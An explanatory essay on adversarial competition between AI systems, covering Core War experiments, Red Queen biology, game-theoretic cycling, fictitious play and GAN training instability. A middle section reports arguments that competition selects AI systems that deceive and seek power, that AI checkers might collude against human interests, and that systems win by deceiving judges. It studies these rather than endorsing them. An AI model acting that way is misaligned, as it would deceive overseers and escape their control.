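# Does adversarial competition between AI systems produce robustness or escalation?

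## The question, its terms and the two opposing views

Competition between AI systems is adversarial when one system's gain is wholly or largely another's loss and at least one of them adapts. Developers set up some of these contests on purpose, by having a program play a game against copies of itself until it plays well, or by training one model to attack another so that the defender learns to resist. Other contests arise unplanned when companies release rival systems into the same market or network. Much of the vocabulary for these contests comes from evolutionary biology and game theory, where researchers began studying adapting opponents earlier.

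Clark, in *Import AI 440*, a newsletter on AI research, describes a contest that researchers at the Japanese company Sakana ran in Core War, a programming game from the 1980s. Two or more short programs, called warriors, share one block of computer memory and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior attacks by writing invalid instructions into its opponents' memory, so that the opponents crash when they execute them, while keeping its own processes alive. Sakana's researchers had a large language model write new warriors and modify old ones. In every round, the new warriors fought the champions of all earlier rounds.

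Competition might make the warriors more robust, able to survive whatever program is loaded into memory beside them. Or it might only produce escalation, in which each warrior finds a new way to crash the last but gets no better against unfamiliar opponents. Sakana's researchers found that over many rounds the warriors did better against human-written warriors they had never fought, although the skill they had improved was crashing other programs while surviving themselves.

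### Terms

Robustness means performing well against opponents or inputs that a system did not meet in training, including those designed to make it fail. A chess program that always beats its training partner has therefore not shown that it is robust. Escalation means that both sides increase their offensive ability, costs or use of harmful means in response to each other. An attacker that improves against an unchanging defence is a problem for the defender, but this is not escalation.

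Coevolution is the evolution of two or more populations in which the success of each depends on the current state of the others. The members of a population can be animals, neural networks or short programs. The process needs only variation among them and a rule by which the more successful ones leave more copies. Self-play is the training of an agent against itself, its past versions or close relatives. It is appealing largely because it supplies an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage, but that opponent is likely to have the same blind spots as the learner. Many of these contests are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

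### The Red Queen and the arms race

The biological idea behind the question goes back to a paper of 1973 by the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen, "A New Evolutionary Law". Van Valen had looked at how long groups of organisms last in the fossil record. As Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, explains, the survivors in most groups dwindle exponentially. If N₀ species start out, the number left after time t is

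N(t) = N₀e^(−δt),

where δ is the extinction rate, and half of the species have gone after a time of ln 2/δ. The surprise is that δ stays constant. A lineage that has had ages to adapt is as likely to disappear in the next million years as a young one, and later work found modern mammals no safer from extinction than their ancestors 200 million years ago.

If adaptation improves a species, this looks odd. Van Valen's explanation was that most of what a species has to adapt to is other species, and they are adapting too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that in her country one has to run as hard as one can merely to stay put. Three years later Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution*, gave the hypothesis an exact form: whatever fitness one species gains, the species it interacts with lose between them, and whatever it loses, they gain. Writing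 wᵢ for the fitness of species i, that is

Δwᵢ = −Σ Δwⱼ, summed over all the other species j.

Fitness here roughly means control of the energy that organisms get from food or sunlight. When one plant absorbs light, no other plant can use it, so evolution becomes a zero-sum game.

Biologists still argue about the fossil evidence. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) report in *Running with the Red Queen* that the law of constant extinction has proved controversial, and Solé describes a rival view in which climate and geology dominate over long periods. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) nonetheless call one part of the idea well justified, namely that most adaptive challenges come from interactions among individuals over limited local resources. The fossil dispute matters little for contests between machines, but a warning about scores carries over. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term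 Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, point out that a flat score in a two-sided contest can mean that neither side is improving or that both are improving at the same rate. A rising score can mean that one side got better or that its opponent got worse.

Dawkins and Krebs brought the phrase "arms race" into the discussion in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in one lineage, such as a predator, changes the selection pressure on another, such as its prey, which then evolves a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, runaway escalation may follow. A lineage under strong selection can out-evolve one under weak selection, which Dawkins and Krebs call the life-dinner principle because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A defence can also be excellent at one point of attack and nearly absent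 at another. Birds that raise cuckoos, for example, are very good at spotting a cuckoo's egg in the nest but very bad at spotting the nestling, which Dawkins and Krebs also use the arms race to explain.

They list four ways in which a race can end:

- One lineage drives the other to extinction. The nearest thing among learning systems is disengagement: one side wins every time, so the results no longer tell either side which of its changes are improvements, and learning stops.
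- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own.
- Both sides come to rest at a mutual local optimum, where no small change helps either of them although a large one might. Flowers and bees are the example. Two programs in this state can look finished and still have a weakness that a stranger would find quickly.
- The race has no stable end and cycles.

Simione and Nolfi describe how two competing populations can cycle through the same strategies. The first population uses strategy A, which beats the second population's strategy B. The second switches to C, which beats A, and the first responds with D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the second returns to B and the first returns to A. Each of these four changes improves a population's performance against its current opponent, but together they return both populations to where they began. The cycle arises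 because the strategies are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Simione and Nolfi call cycling the most common outcome in earlier competitive experiments.

Robustness and escalation are two results among several, and a contest can produce both, either or neither. The Core War programs gained both general strength and destructive skill. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), a simulation study, points to improvement without an arms race, since coevolution there led to "non-escalating exploration of behavioral space" and increasingly intelligent behaviour. A cycling pair can keep competing indefinitely without producing robustness or escalation. Escalation can even destroy the side that takes part in it. *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008), a blog post on the arms-race paper, quotes the paper's conclusion that such a runaway process might eventually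 hasten the extinction of the lineage.

Which of these happens depends a good deal on circumstances. Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three patterns in nature. In escalation, both sides push the same trait further. In fluctuation, common types fall victim to the enemy while rare types spread until they become common themselves. In a chase, the victim keeps evolving new forms and the exploiter follows. Their most telling example is a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a virus that infects it. In a rich liquid medium, the two began with an arms race in which resistance and infectivity both rose, then settled into fluctuation, apparently because more resistance would have reduced the bacterium's fitness too much. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the same pair fluctuated from the start. Whether they escalated depended on how much fitness they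 lost by getting stronger. This matters for AI because whoever designs a contest between AI systems also determines much of what each system gives up to get stronger.

### Rivals as checks on one another

The hopeful view of competition among AI systems is modelled on human institutions. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, the writer and futurist David Brin (2023) argues that societies have kept powerful people in check by setting them against each other under rules, in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, and that AI systems could hold each other accountable in the same way. Brin (2026) calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

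For this to work, Brin says, the most capable systems must be separate individuals, because parts of one system, or tools controlled by a single corporation or government, cannot be rivals. They also need a reason to expose each other's faults, and he suggests rewarding them with memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world. Systems that grow more capable and behave benevolently should be allowed to reproduce by dividing into smaller entities that can keep competing fairly. When a reader objected that this invites an AI arms race and would need rules and referees, Brin agreed and said that this was his point. He also expects that some system will try to cheat.

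The factual premise is that what worked among humans will also work among machines, so that a rival will find faults and report them, and somebody can still enforce the rules when it does. Human courts and markets only partly support this, because their participants have broadly similar abilities and cannot make thousands of copies of themselves overnight. In biology, species that merely compete for the same resource tend to grow apart, as Brockhurst and colleagues note, and the pressure between them weakens. Rival AI systems might likewise settle into separate niches and leave each other alone. The bounty for exposing faults is meant to prevent that, and much of the proposal depends on it.

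K. Eric Drexler makes a narrower argument. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind with its own goals. People could use some of these systems to check others, but the systems might collude. According to the summary reproduced in the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, successful collusion tends to become harder as the actors differ more in capability, knowledge, situation and role, and as their roles become more adversarial. Examples of such roles are auditors, competitors and red teams (groups that attack a system to find its faults). Drexler concludes that collusion among systems that only answer questions "can readily be avoided", so nothing prevents people from applying even superintelligent systems to problems of AI safety.

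Drexler's argument depends on the systems being truly diverse. Two models trained on similar text by similar methods may share errors and habits even if their developers give them different roles, in which case one will miss the other's mistakes without any agreement between them. Critics also raise a deeper objection, that systems far more capable than people might find a bargain that suits all of them at human expense, and adversarial roles would not stop them if they gained more from the bargain. Experiments can test Drexler's premise, which gives him an advantage over Brin. Researchers can vary how similar two models are, reward them for catching each other and count how often they do.

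### Competition as a selector of harmful traits

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put the opposite case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection can act on any population, living or not, if its members vary, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, developers model new ones on old ones, and the ones that serve their users' competitive ends spread. He concludes that companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals will favour systems that take over human roles, deceive when it helps them and gain power, whether or not anyone wanted those traits. His proposed countermeasures include designing the systems' motivations carefully, limiting their actions and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

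The argument holds only if selection among AI systems is strong enough to override their designers' intentions and favors selfish or deceptive variants. Both are empirical questions. Selection can also produce tameness, as it did when breeders made dogs tamer than wolves. Hendrycks's reply is, in effect, that developers rushing to keep up with competitors are not free to select for tameness.

Brin (2026) is closer to Hendrycks on the first of those facts than one might expect. He argues in *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?* that nothing can prevent Darwinian processes from acting on AI systems, and that over a billion years such processes brought slow progress through a great deal of death. He disagrees with Hendrycks about what rules can do about it. His own scheme uses selection, by letting benevolent systems reproduce. It would select for benevolence only to the extent that someone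 can measure it, and otherwise for appearing benevolent to whoever hands out the reward.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, has a broader scope and makes less definite claims. It sorts failures in groups of AI agents into miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims fail to work together; conflict, where their aims clash; and collusion, where they cooperate against the interests of others. The factors it lists as raising the risk include selection pressures, which can favour undesirable dispositions, and destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops. Its premise is that interaction produces dangers that tests of one system at a time will miss. The report does not simply oppose competition. Too much rivalry can lead to conflict, but collusion is often a danger of too little, so a measure that reduces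 one may well increase the other.

### How to judge a contest

Judging whether competition has produced robustness or escalation requires knowing how a system performs against opponents it has not met and what abilities it acquired while competing. A win rate alone cannot settle the question.

Simione and Nolfi distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress, against past opponents, and global progress, against all possible opponents. Only global progress amounts to robustness, and a system can easily make one kind of progress without another. Brockhurst and colleagues report that parasites are better at infecting hosts from their own locality than hosts from elsewhere. The Core War results can mislead in a similar way. Clark reports that a warrior the language model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7% of the human-written warriors, while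 a set of specialists, each evolved against one particular human warrior, together beat 89.1%. Every specialist had trained on the opponent it was meant to beat, so the higher figure measures how well evolution can fit a known opponent. Since nobody can test against all possible opponents, experimenters either hold some opponents back from training or fix the defence and then train a new attacker against it. A new attacker is usually the harder test, because it can search for weaknesses that the original opponents did not exploit.

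The second part requires examining how a system wins. It can earn the same score by defending better, attacking better, deceiving a judge or exploiting a bug in the rules, but these methods have very different consequences outside the contest. A system may even pass the test against unfamiliar opponents because it has learned something its developers would never have chosen to teach it.

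## What game theory predicts for two opposed learners

Game theory describes a contest by listing the strategies open to each player and the payoffs from every pair of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one number per pair is enough, since whatever the first player wins, the second loses. A player can use a single strategy (a pure strategy) or choose among several at random with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). Here, u(x, y) is the amount the first player wins on average when it plays the mixed strategy x and the second plays y.

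In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has to announce a pure strategy in advance loses every round. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this disadvantage disappears once players can announce mixtures instead. As Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) state this minimax theorem in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value v such that

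max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Both orders give the same result, so a player who chooses its probabilities well loses nothing by revealing them.

Two such mixtures, one for each player, form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The first player's equilibrium mixture is robust by definition, because it wins at least v on average against every possible y, including new opponents and those designed with full knowledge of it. But this guarantee covers only strategies within the game as described, so it does not extend to an opponent who exploits a bug in the rules.

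Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. If the game treats both players alike, its value is 0, and a strategy's exploitability is what the best possible opponent would win against it. Researchers often add the two players' exploitabilities together, and the sum is zero only at an equilibrium. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use this sum in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* and note that it is easy to compute in small enough games. In a game as large as Go, nobody can find the best possible opponent, so a newly trained attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability.

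### A game with three strategies

An equilibrium always exists, but two learners may never reach it. A small game shows why. Strategies A, B and C have skill ratings of 2, 1 and 0, and each beats a lower-rated one by the difference in ratings. Now add a rock-paper-scissors term of size c, which helps A against B, B against C, and C against A. The row player's payoffs are then:

| | against A | against B | against C |
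|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 + c | 2 − c |
| B | −(1 + c) | 0 | 1 + c |
| C | c − 2 | −(1 + c) | 0 |

Suppose a learner starts with C and always switches to whatever does best against its latest version. With c = 1, the best reply to C is B, the best reply to B is A, and nothing beats A. The learner settles on A, the equilibrium.

With c = 3, A beats B by 4 and B beats C by 4, but C now beats A by 1. The learner keeps cycling from C to B to A and back to C. The winner between A and C changes at c = 2, where they tie.

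The game with c = 3 still has an equilibrium. If a mixture plays A, B and C with probabilities p, q and r, then A earns 4q − r against it, B earns 4r − 4p and C earns p − 4q. All three are zero when p = r = 4q, which gives the mixture (4/9, 1/9, 4/9). No opponent can beat this mixture on average. A player who always uses A can lose 1 per round, and one who always uses B or C can lose 4. Playing the three strategies equally often, as the cycling learner does in the long run, is no safer than always playing A, because it loses 1 per round on average to an opponent who plays A.

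C has the lowest rating, but the equilibrium uses it as often as it uses A because C is the only strategy that beats A. A developer who discarded C as too weak would conclude that A was unbeatable. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

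Robust play also gives up winnings against weak opponents here. Strategy A wins 4 per round against an opponent who always plays B, while the equilibrium mixture only breaks even against any opponent, however badly they play.

### Skill and cycles

The example was built from two parts, and Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game splits in this way. In the transitive part, each strategy has a rating and the payoff is the difference between two ratings. In the cyclic part, each strategy's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population. Averaging each strategy's payoff against all the strategies recovers the ratings. In the example the averages are 1, 0 and −1, the original ratings less 1, whatever the value of c. Subtracting the transitive part from the payoffs leaves the cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the split to preferences among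 language-model outputs and includes a proof that the split is unique.

But it is unique only for a given population. If C enters the c = 3 game twice, B has the highest average, with 1 compared to 1/2 for A, even though no strategy has changed. A league table of AI systems has the same weakness, because its order can depend on how many similar systems take part.

Training against the latest version of oneself works when the transitive part of the game dominates. Balduzzi and colleagues write that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. Whether competition produces lasting improvement therefore depends partly on how cyclic the game is.

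In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that a game's strategies form a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling at each skill level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. In the example, c would be large among middling players and shrink as they improve.

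"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill can be enormous. Two Go players can use their early moves on separate halves of the board to signal which strategy each is following, then look up in a table which of them should win and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies. The players can signal about 1,000 bits this way, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No one would play like this to win, and the proof shows only that such cycles exist, not that learners get caught in them.

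To test whether real games have the spinning-top shape, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of several board and card games. They varied the depth and random seed of standard search programs and included some players that tried to lose. They also used the strategies of a learning system for the video game StarCraft II. All the real games showed the shape.

They then simulated learning. A population began with the weakest players, and at each step the weakest new player that could beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Choosing the weakest kept the task from being too easy. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which differed between games, nearly all runs reached the best strategies. In the disc game, an artificial game with no transitive part, no population was large enough to avoid cycling.

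The spinning top hypothesis gives a reason to expect competition to produce robustness when strong players face enough different opponents. It remains unproven at the highest skill levels, because the test included only players that its designers could build. Even in 3 × 3 Go, the strongest players needed some variety of style. Nobody can calculate the critical population size of a large game without searching the whole game, which would make training unnecessary.

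### Answering the whole history

A learner can also respond to everything its opponent has done so far. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each player counts how often the other has used each strategy and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the frequencies converge to equilibrium.

In the game with c = 3, if both players start at C and change only when another strategy is strictly better, they play C once, B twice, A 16 times, C 18 times, B 6 times, A 30 times, C 31 times and B 9 times. After these 113 rounds the shares of A, B and C are 41%, 15% and 44%, close to the equilibrium's 44%, 11% and 44%. The best opponent would win only about 0.16 per round against that mixture. Although their record is near equilibrium, the players still cycle, with longer runs of each strategy each time, and at any moment each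 is using one exploitable strategy.

Convergence can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes at most about four times as many rounds. Wang (2025) disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a ten-strategy game in which halving the gap takes eight times as many. The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in each copy cancels progress made in the others. An earlier counterexample needed an adversary to choose between equally good replies, but Wang's has no ties after the first round.

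Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) went further in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructing for every whole number k from 2 upwards a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/k). With 76 strategies, k is 8 and halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to develop the construction and the proof checker Lean to verify it. These games are contrived, and fictitious play is faster in some simpler families, but a guarantee of eventual convergence may be of little use within any realistic amount of training.

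Fictitious play needs a list of all strategies, which no one has for Go or poker. Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, build the list during training:

1. Start with one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each player.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the results in a payoff table.
3. Compute from the table a mixture of policies for each player.
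4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to do well against the opponent's mixture, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

The choice of mixture determines the kind of learner. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the learner that cycled in the example. Equal weights give a form of fictitious play. Using the equilibrium of the current table gives an older method called double oracle, which solves the c = 3 game once it has found all three strategies. But in a large game it may need to find very many strategies, and each new policy is only an approximate best reply. Developers have followed the same idea in training programs to play video games against leagues of past opponents.

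Lanctot and colleagues tested how well agents play with unfamiliar partners in laser tag, where each agent scores by hitting the other with a beam. They trained several pairs that differed only in random seed, then swapped partners. Agents that had simply learned alongside one partner scored 34% less in the new pairings on the smallest map and 72% less on the hardest. With a parallel version of the new method, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. Because the score adds up both players' hits, these drops measure how narrowly the agents had adapted to their partners, not how much a determined opponent could make them lose.

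The poker experiment used a six-card game, which was small enough to compute exploitability. A neural-network version of fictitious play was less exploitable than the new method, but the new method won more against a set of fixed opponents. The ranking therefore depended on whether the methods were tested against a worst-case opponent or a particular group of opponents.

Variety in the population helps too, but some of the benefit comes from keeping old versions. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several methods on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. Self-play did worst when they judged it by its final agent. When they judged it by all the agents it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods, though it still came last in a second game.

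### Why common learning rules circle

Most learning systems adjust their probabilities gradually instead of jumping to a best reply. Mertikopoulos and colleagues analysed a large family of such rules, called follow the regularized leader. Each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned and favours those with high totals, while a penalty term discourages putting too much probability on any one strategy. The family includes multiplicative weights, which makes a strategy's probability grow exponentially with its total, and a form of gradient descent.

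A player's regret is the average amount per round by which it has fallen short of the best single strategy in hindsight. Under these rules, regret shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. When this happens for both players in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium.

The learners' current strategies need not converge. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that if the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, as the c = 3 game does, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Their proof is for continuous time, where players adjust smoothly, and it combines two facts. First, if many pairs of learners start from slightly different positions, the region they occupy (measured in differences between the running totals) can change shape but not volume, so they cannot all converge on one point. Second, a measure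 of the two players' combined distance from equilibrium stays constant because the payoffs cancel. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) likens this distance to energy in physics. A frictionless pendulum keeps swinging because its energy stays constant. Play is certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, as when c = 1.

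Real learners update in discrete steps, which can make matters worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that players using multiplicative weights move away from an equilibrium that uses every strategy and towards the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability, even if the steps shrink over time. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to fool another, can circle in the same way even when each network has only one parameter.

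If a developer releases the latest version of a system instead of a random draw from all its past versions, a good average across versions offers no protection. The circling comes from the learning rule, not from competition itself. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proved that "optimistic" variants of the rule bring the current strategies to equilibrium. An optimistic learner treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, which damps the circling.

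How quickly two opposed learners can approach equilibrium depends on what they observe. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* a 2025 result by Fiegel and colleagues for players who see only their own payoffs. These players' average strategies can approach equilibrium at the rate 1/√t, but their current strategies can do no better than t^(−1/3) in expectation. Hait and colleagues show that the current strategies can match the faster rate if players also see what their opponent did. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives a guarantee that also has the best possible dependence on the number of strategies, up to logarithmic factors. These guarantees apply to games that fit in a payoff table and do not automatically carry over to large neural networks.

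### Contests that are not zero-sum and costs outside the payoff

Few contests outside board games are strictly zero-sum. Two companies in a price war can both lose money, and two armed forces can both be worse off after building more weapons. When the players' interests overlap, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed value against every opponent. There may be several equilibria, some worse for both sides than others, and fictitious play may not converge to any of them.

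Success in zero-sum games is poor evidence of how a learner will behave in games where both sides could lose. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) tested several learning rules on both kinds of game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play, policy-space response oracles and an optimistic gradient method all came very close to equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe by hunting a hare alone, and both outcomes are equilibria. Over 30 runs of that game, the average probability of cooperating was only 0.47 for fictitious play, 0.23 for policy-space response oracles and 0.60 for the optimistic method. A plain evolutionary method cooperated almost every time in Stag Hunt but drifted away from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors.

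Escalation is hard even to express in a zero-sum game. If both players double their spending on attack and remain evenly matched, the payoff is still zero. Subtracting the spending from both players' payoffs would capture their shared loss, but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

Harm to outsiders is missing for a similar reason. Balduzzi and colleagues define an agent entirely by how it performs against other agents, and treat two agents with identical results as interchangeable. This is sensible for finding strong strategies, but it gives a learner no reason to prefer a Core War program that defends itself over one that wins just as often by crashing others.

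## Training instability in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that compete during training so that one learns to produce realistic data, usually images. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image from the training data or a generated one and estimates the probability that it is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, and expected competition to improve both until nobody could tell the forgeries from the real thing. In practice, the two networks often failed to converge, and researchers have spent more than a decade studying why.

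### The game and its ideal end point

Let D(x) be the probability the discriminator gives that image x is real, and G(z) the image that the generator makes from random numbers z. The two networks play a zero-sum game with the payoff

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average E runs over real images and the second over random inputs. V is high when the discriminator gives high probabilities to real images and low ones to generated images. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V and the generator's to lower it, usually in alternating small steps.

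For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)),

where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of x among real and generated images. If a kind of image is three times as common among the real ones, the best answer is 3/4. Against this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator can then only answer 1/2 for every image.

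A generator whose images had the same distribution as real ones would be robust against any discriminator, even a new and much better one, because there would be no difference to find. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator reaches its optimum after every generator step and the generator can adjust the probability of each image directly. Real GANs meet neither condition. Their training adjusts network parameters instead of probabilities, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proofs depend on a convexity that the game loses when the generator and discriminator are deep networks.

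### A GAN with two parameters

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to a GAN simple enough to solve by hand, called the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs a single number θ. The discriminator gives a number x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely fake". With the simplest loss, which is linear, the discriminator adjusts ψ to raise the payoff ψθ, and the generator adjusts θ to lower it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every number the same score.

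If both adjust continuously, then dθ/dt = −ψ and dψ/dt = θ. The squared distance from equilibrium, θ² + ψ², changes at the rate −2θψ + 2ψθ, which is zero, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever at a constant distance, like the learners in the previous section.

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator. Positive numbers are fake, so the discriminator raises ψ, and the rising slope pushes θ down towards 0. ψ keeps growing for as long as θ is positive, so the slope is steepest when the generator reaches its target, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator then starts to reverse its slope, but by the time the slope is flat again, the generator is at θ = −1, as far from the target as it started.

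Real training takes steps of finite size. If both sides step at once with step size h, the updates are

θ ← θ − hψ and ψ ← ψ + hθ,

and each step multiplies the squared distance by exactly 1 + h². With h = 0.1 the distance grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, which sounds harmless but adds up to about 145 times after 1,000 steps. A smaller step only slows the growth. When the two sides take turns instead, Mescheder and colleagues found that they circle without getting closer. Updating the two networks at different speeds, which other researchers had recommended, did not help either.

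What does help is a zero-centred gradient penalty, which costs the discriminator more the more steeply its score changes with its input. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is γψ²/2, and the discriminator's update becomes

ψ ← ψ + h(θ − γψ).

With γ = 1 and the same step size, the pair spirals inwards. The distance shrinks by about 4.6% per step on average and halves roughly every 15 steps. At γ = 2 the circling disappears and the long-run shrinkage is about 10% per step. A much stronger penalty slows convergence because it leaves the discriminator almost flat, which gives the generator only a small gradient. At γ = 10 the distance shrinks by only about 1% per step.

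### Which assumption decides

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) had proved a seemingly opposite result in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. Ordinary GAN training without any penalty converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one, even though the game is not convex.

The two results are compatible because the Dirac-GAN breaks one of the proof's conditions, that every generator close to the equilibrium must produce data in exactly the same places as the real data. A Dirac generator with θ = 0.01 always outputs 0.01, where there are no real data. The linear loss used above also breaks a second condition, that the loss be curved at zero. The first violation explains the different results, because the pair also circles under the original GAN loss, which is curved at zero.

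When real and generated data overlap, a discriminator with the wrong scores has a higher loss on the real data, which pushes it back towards a flat score. In the Dirac-GAN, the score of the real data is ψ × 0 = 0 for any slope ψ, so a steep slope does not increase the discriminator's loss even when the generator matches the real data exactly.

Images are probably closer to the Dirac-GAN. Natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, so a slightly wrong generator is likely to produce images outside that fraction. However, Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem applies only near an equilibrium, if one exists, and so does the proof by Mescheder and colleagues that gradient penalties work for more general GANs. *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) analyzes another simplified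 GAN and finds that the same game can converge, oscillate or diverge depending on the learning rates, the strength of the penalty and the smoothness of the discriminator.

### When the discriminator wins too easily

GAN training can also fail because one network gets too far ahead of the other. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The new discriminator quickly learned to separate real from generated images perfectly, in some cases in fewer than 50 updates. This happened even with the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good.

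This experiment is a fresh-attacker test, although its purpose was to study training. The generator could compete with the discriminator it was trained alongside but could not fool a new one.

The generator learns only from how the discriminator's output changes when an image changes slightly. A discriminator that classifies every image with certainty gives almost the same output after any small change, so the generator has no direction in which to improve, which is a form of disengagement. In the experiment, the generator's learning signal fell by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 updates of the new discriminator.

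Goodfellow and colleagues had expected the generator's training signal to vanish early in training and proposed a different generator loss, which rewards a high D(G(z)) instead of penalising a high 1 − D(G(z)). With that loss the signal did not vanish, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that it became large and noisy as the discriminator improved, and that following it made the images worse. With either loss, developers had to keep the discriminator good enough to be informative but not so good that it ruined the generator's updates. Adding random noise to both real and generated images can avoid this problem by making their distributions overlap.

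### Mode collapse

A mode is a cluster of similar data, such as all the images of the digit 7. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the modes, or in the extreme case the same image for every random input. Each image may look perfect, so checking images one at a time will not reveal the problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could lead to what they called "the Helvetica scenario." The generator's best strategy against a fixed discriminator is to produce only the image that the discriminator scores highest. It then becomes very good at beating that one discriminator but useless for its intended purpose.

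Researchers disagree about why mode collapse happens when both networks are learning. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, when the discriminator is perfect, the alternative generator loss penalises unrealistic images heavily but missing modes hardly at all. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, objected that the discriminator in real training is never perfect. They suggested that the networks get stuck at a bad local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change, much like the flowers and bees of Dawkins and Krebs. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, they saw the discriminator's score become very steep around some real images when the generator collapsed, and penalising that steepness made training more stable. Steepness could be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause, but the penalty's success is some evidence for their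 explanation.

### Gradient penalties and R3GAN

The simplest penalties that Mescheder and colleagues proposed are R1, which penalises the squared gradient of the discriminator's score at real images, and R2, which does the same at generated ones. On a dataset with 1,000 categories and on large pictures of faces, training without a penalty soon ended in mode collapse, while R1 kept it stable. The widely used StyleGAN series adopted R1 but added many other tricks, some for stability and others for variety, and GANs kept a reputation for being hard to train.

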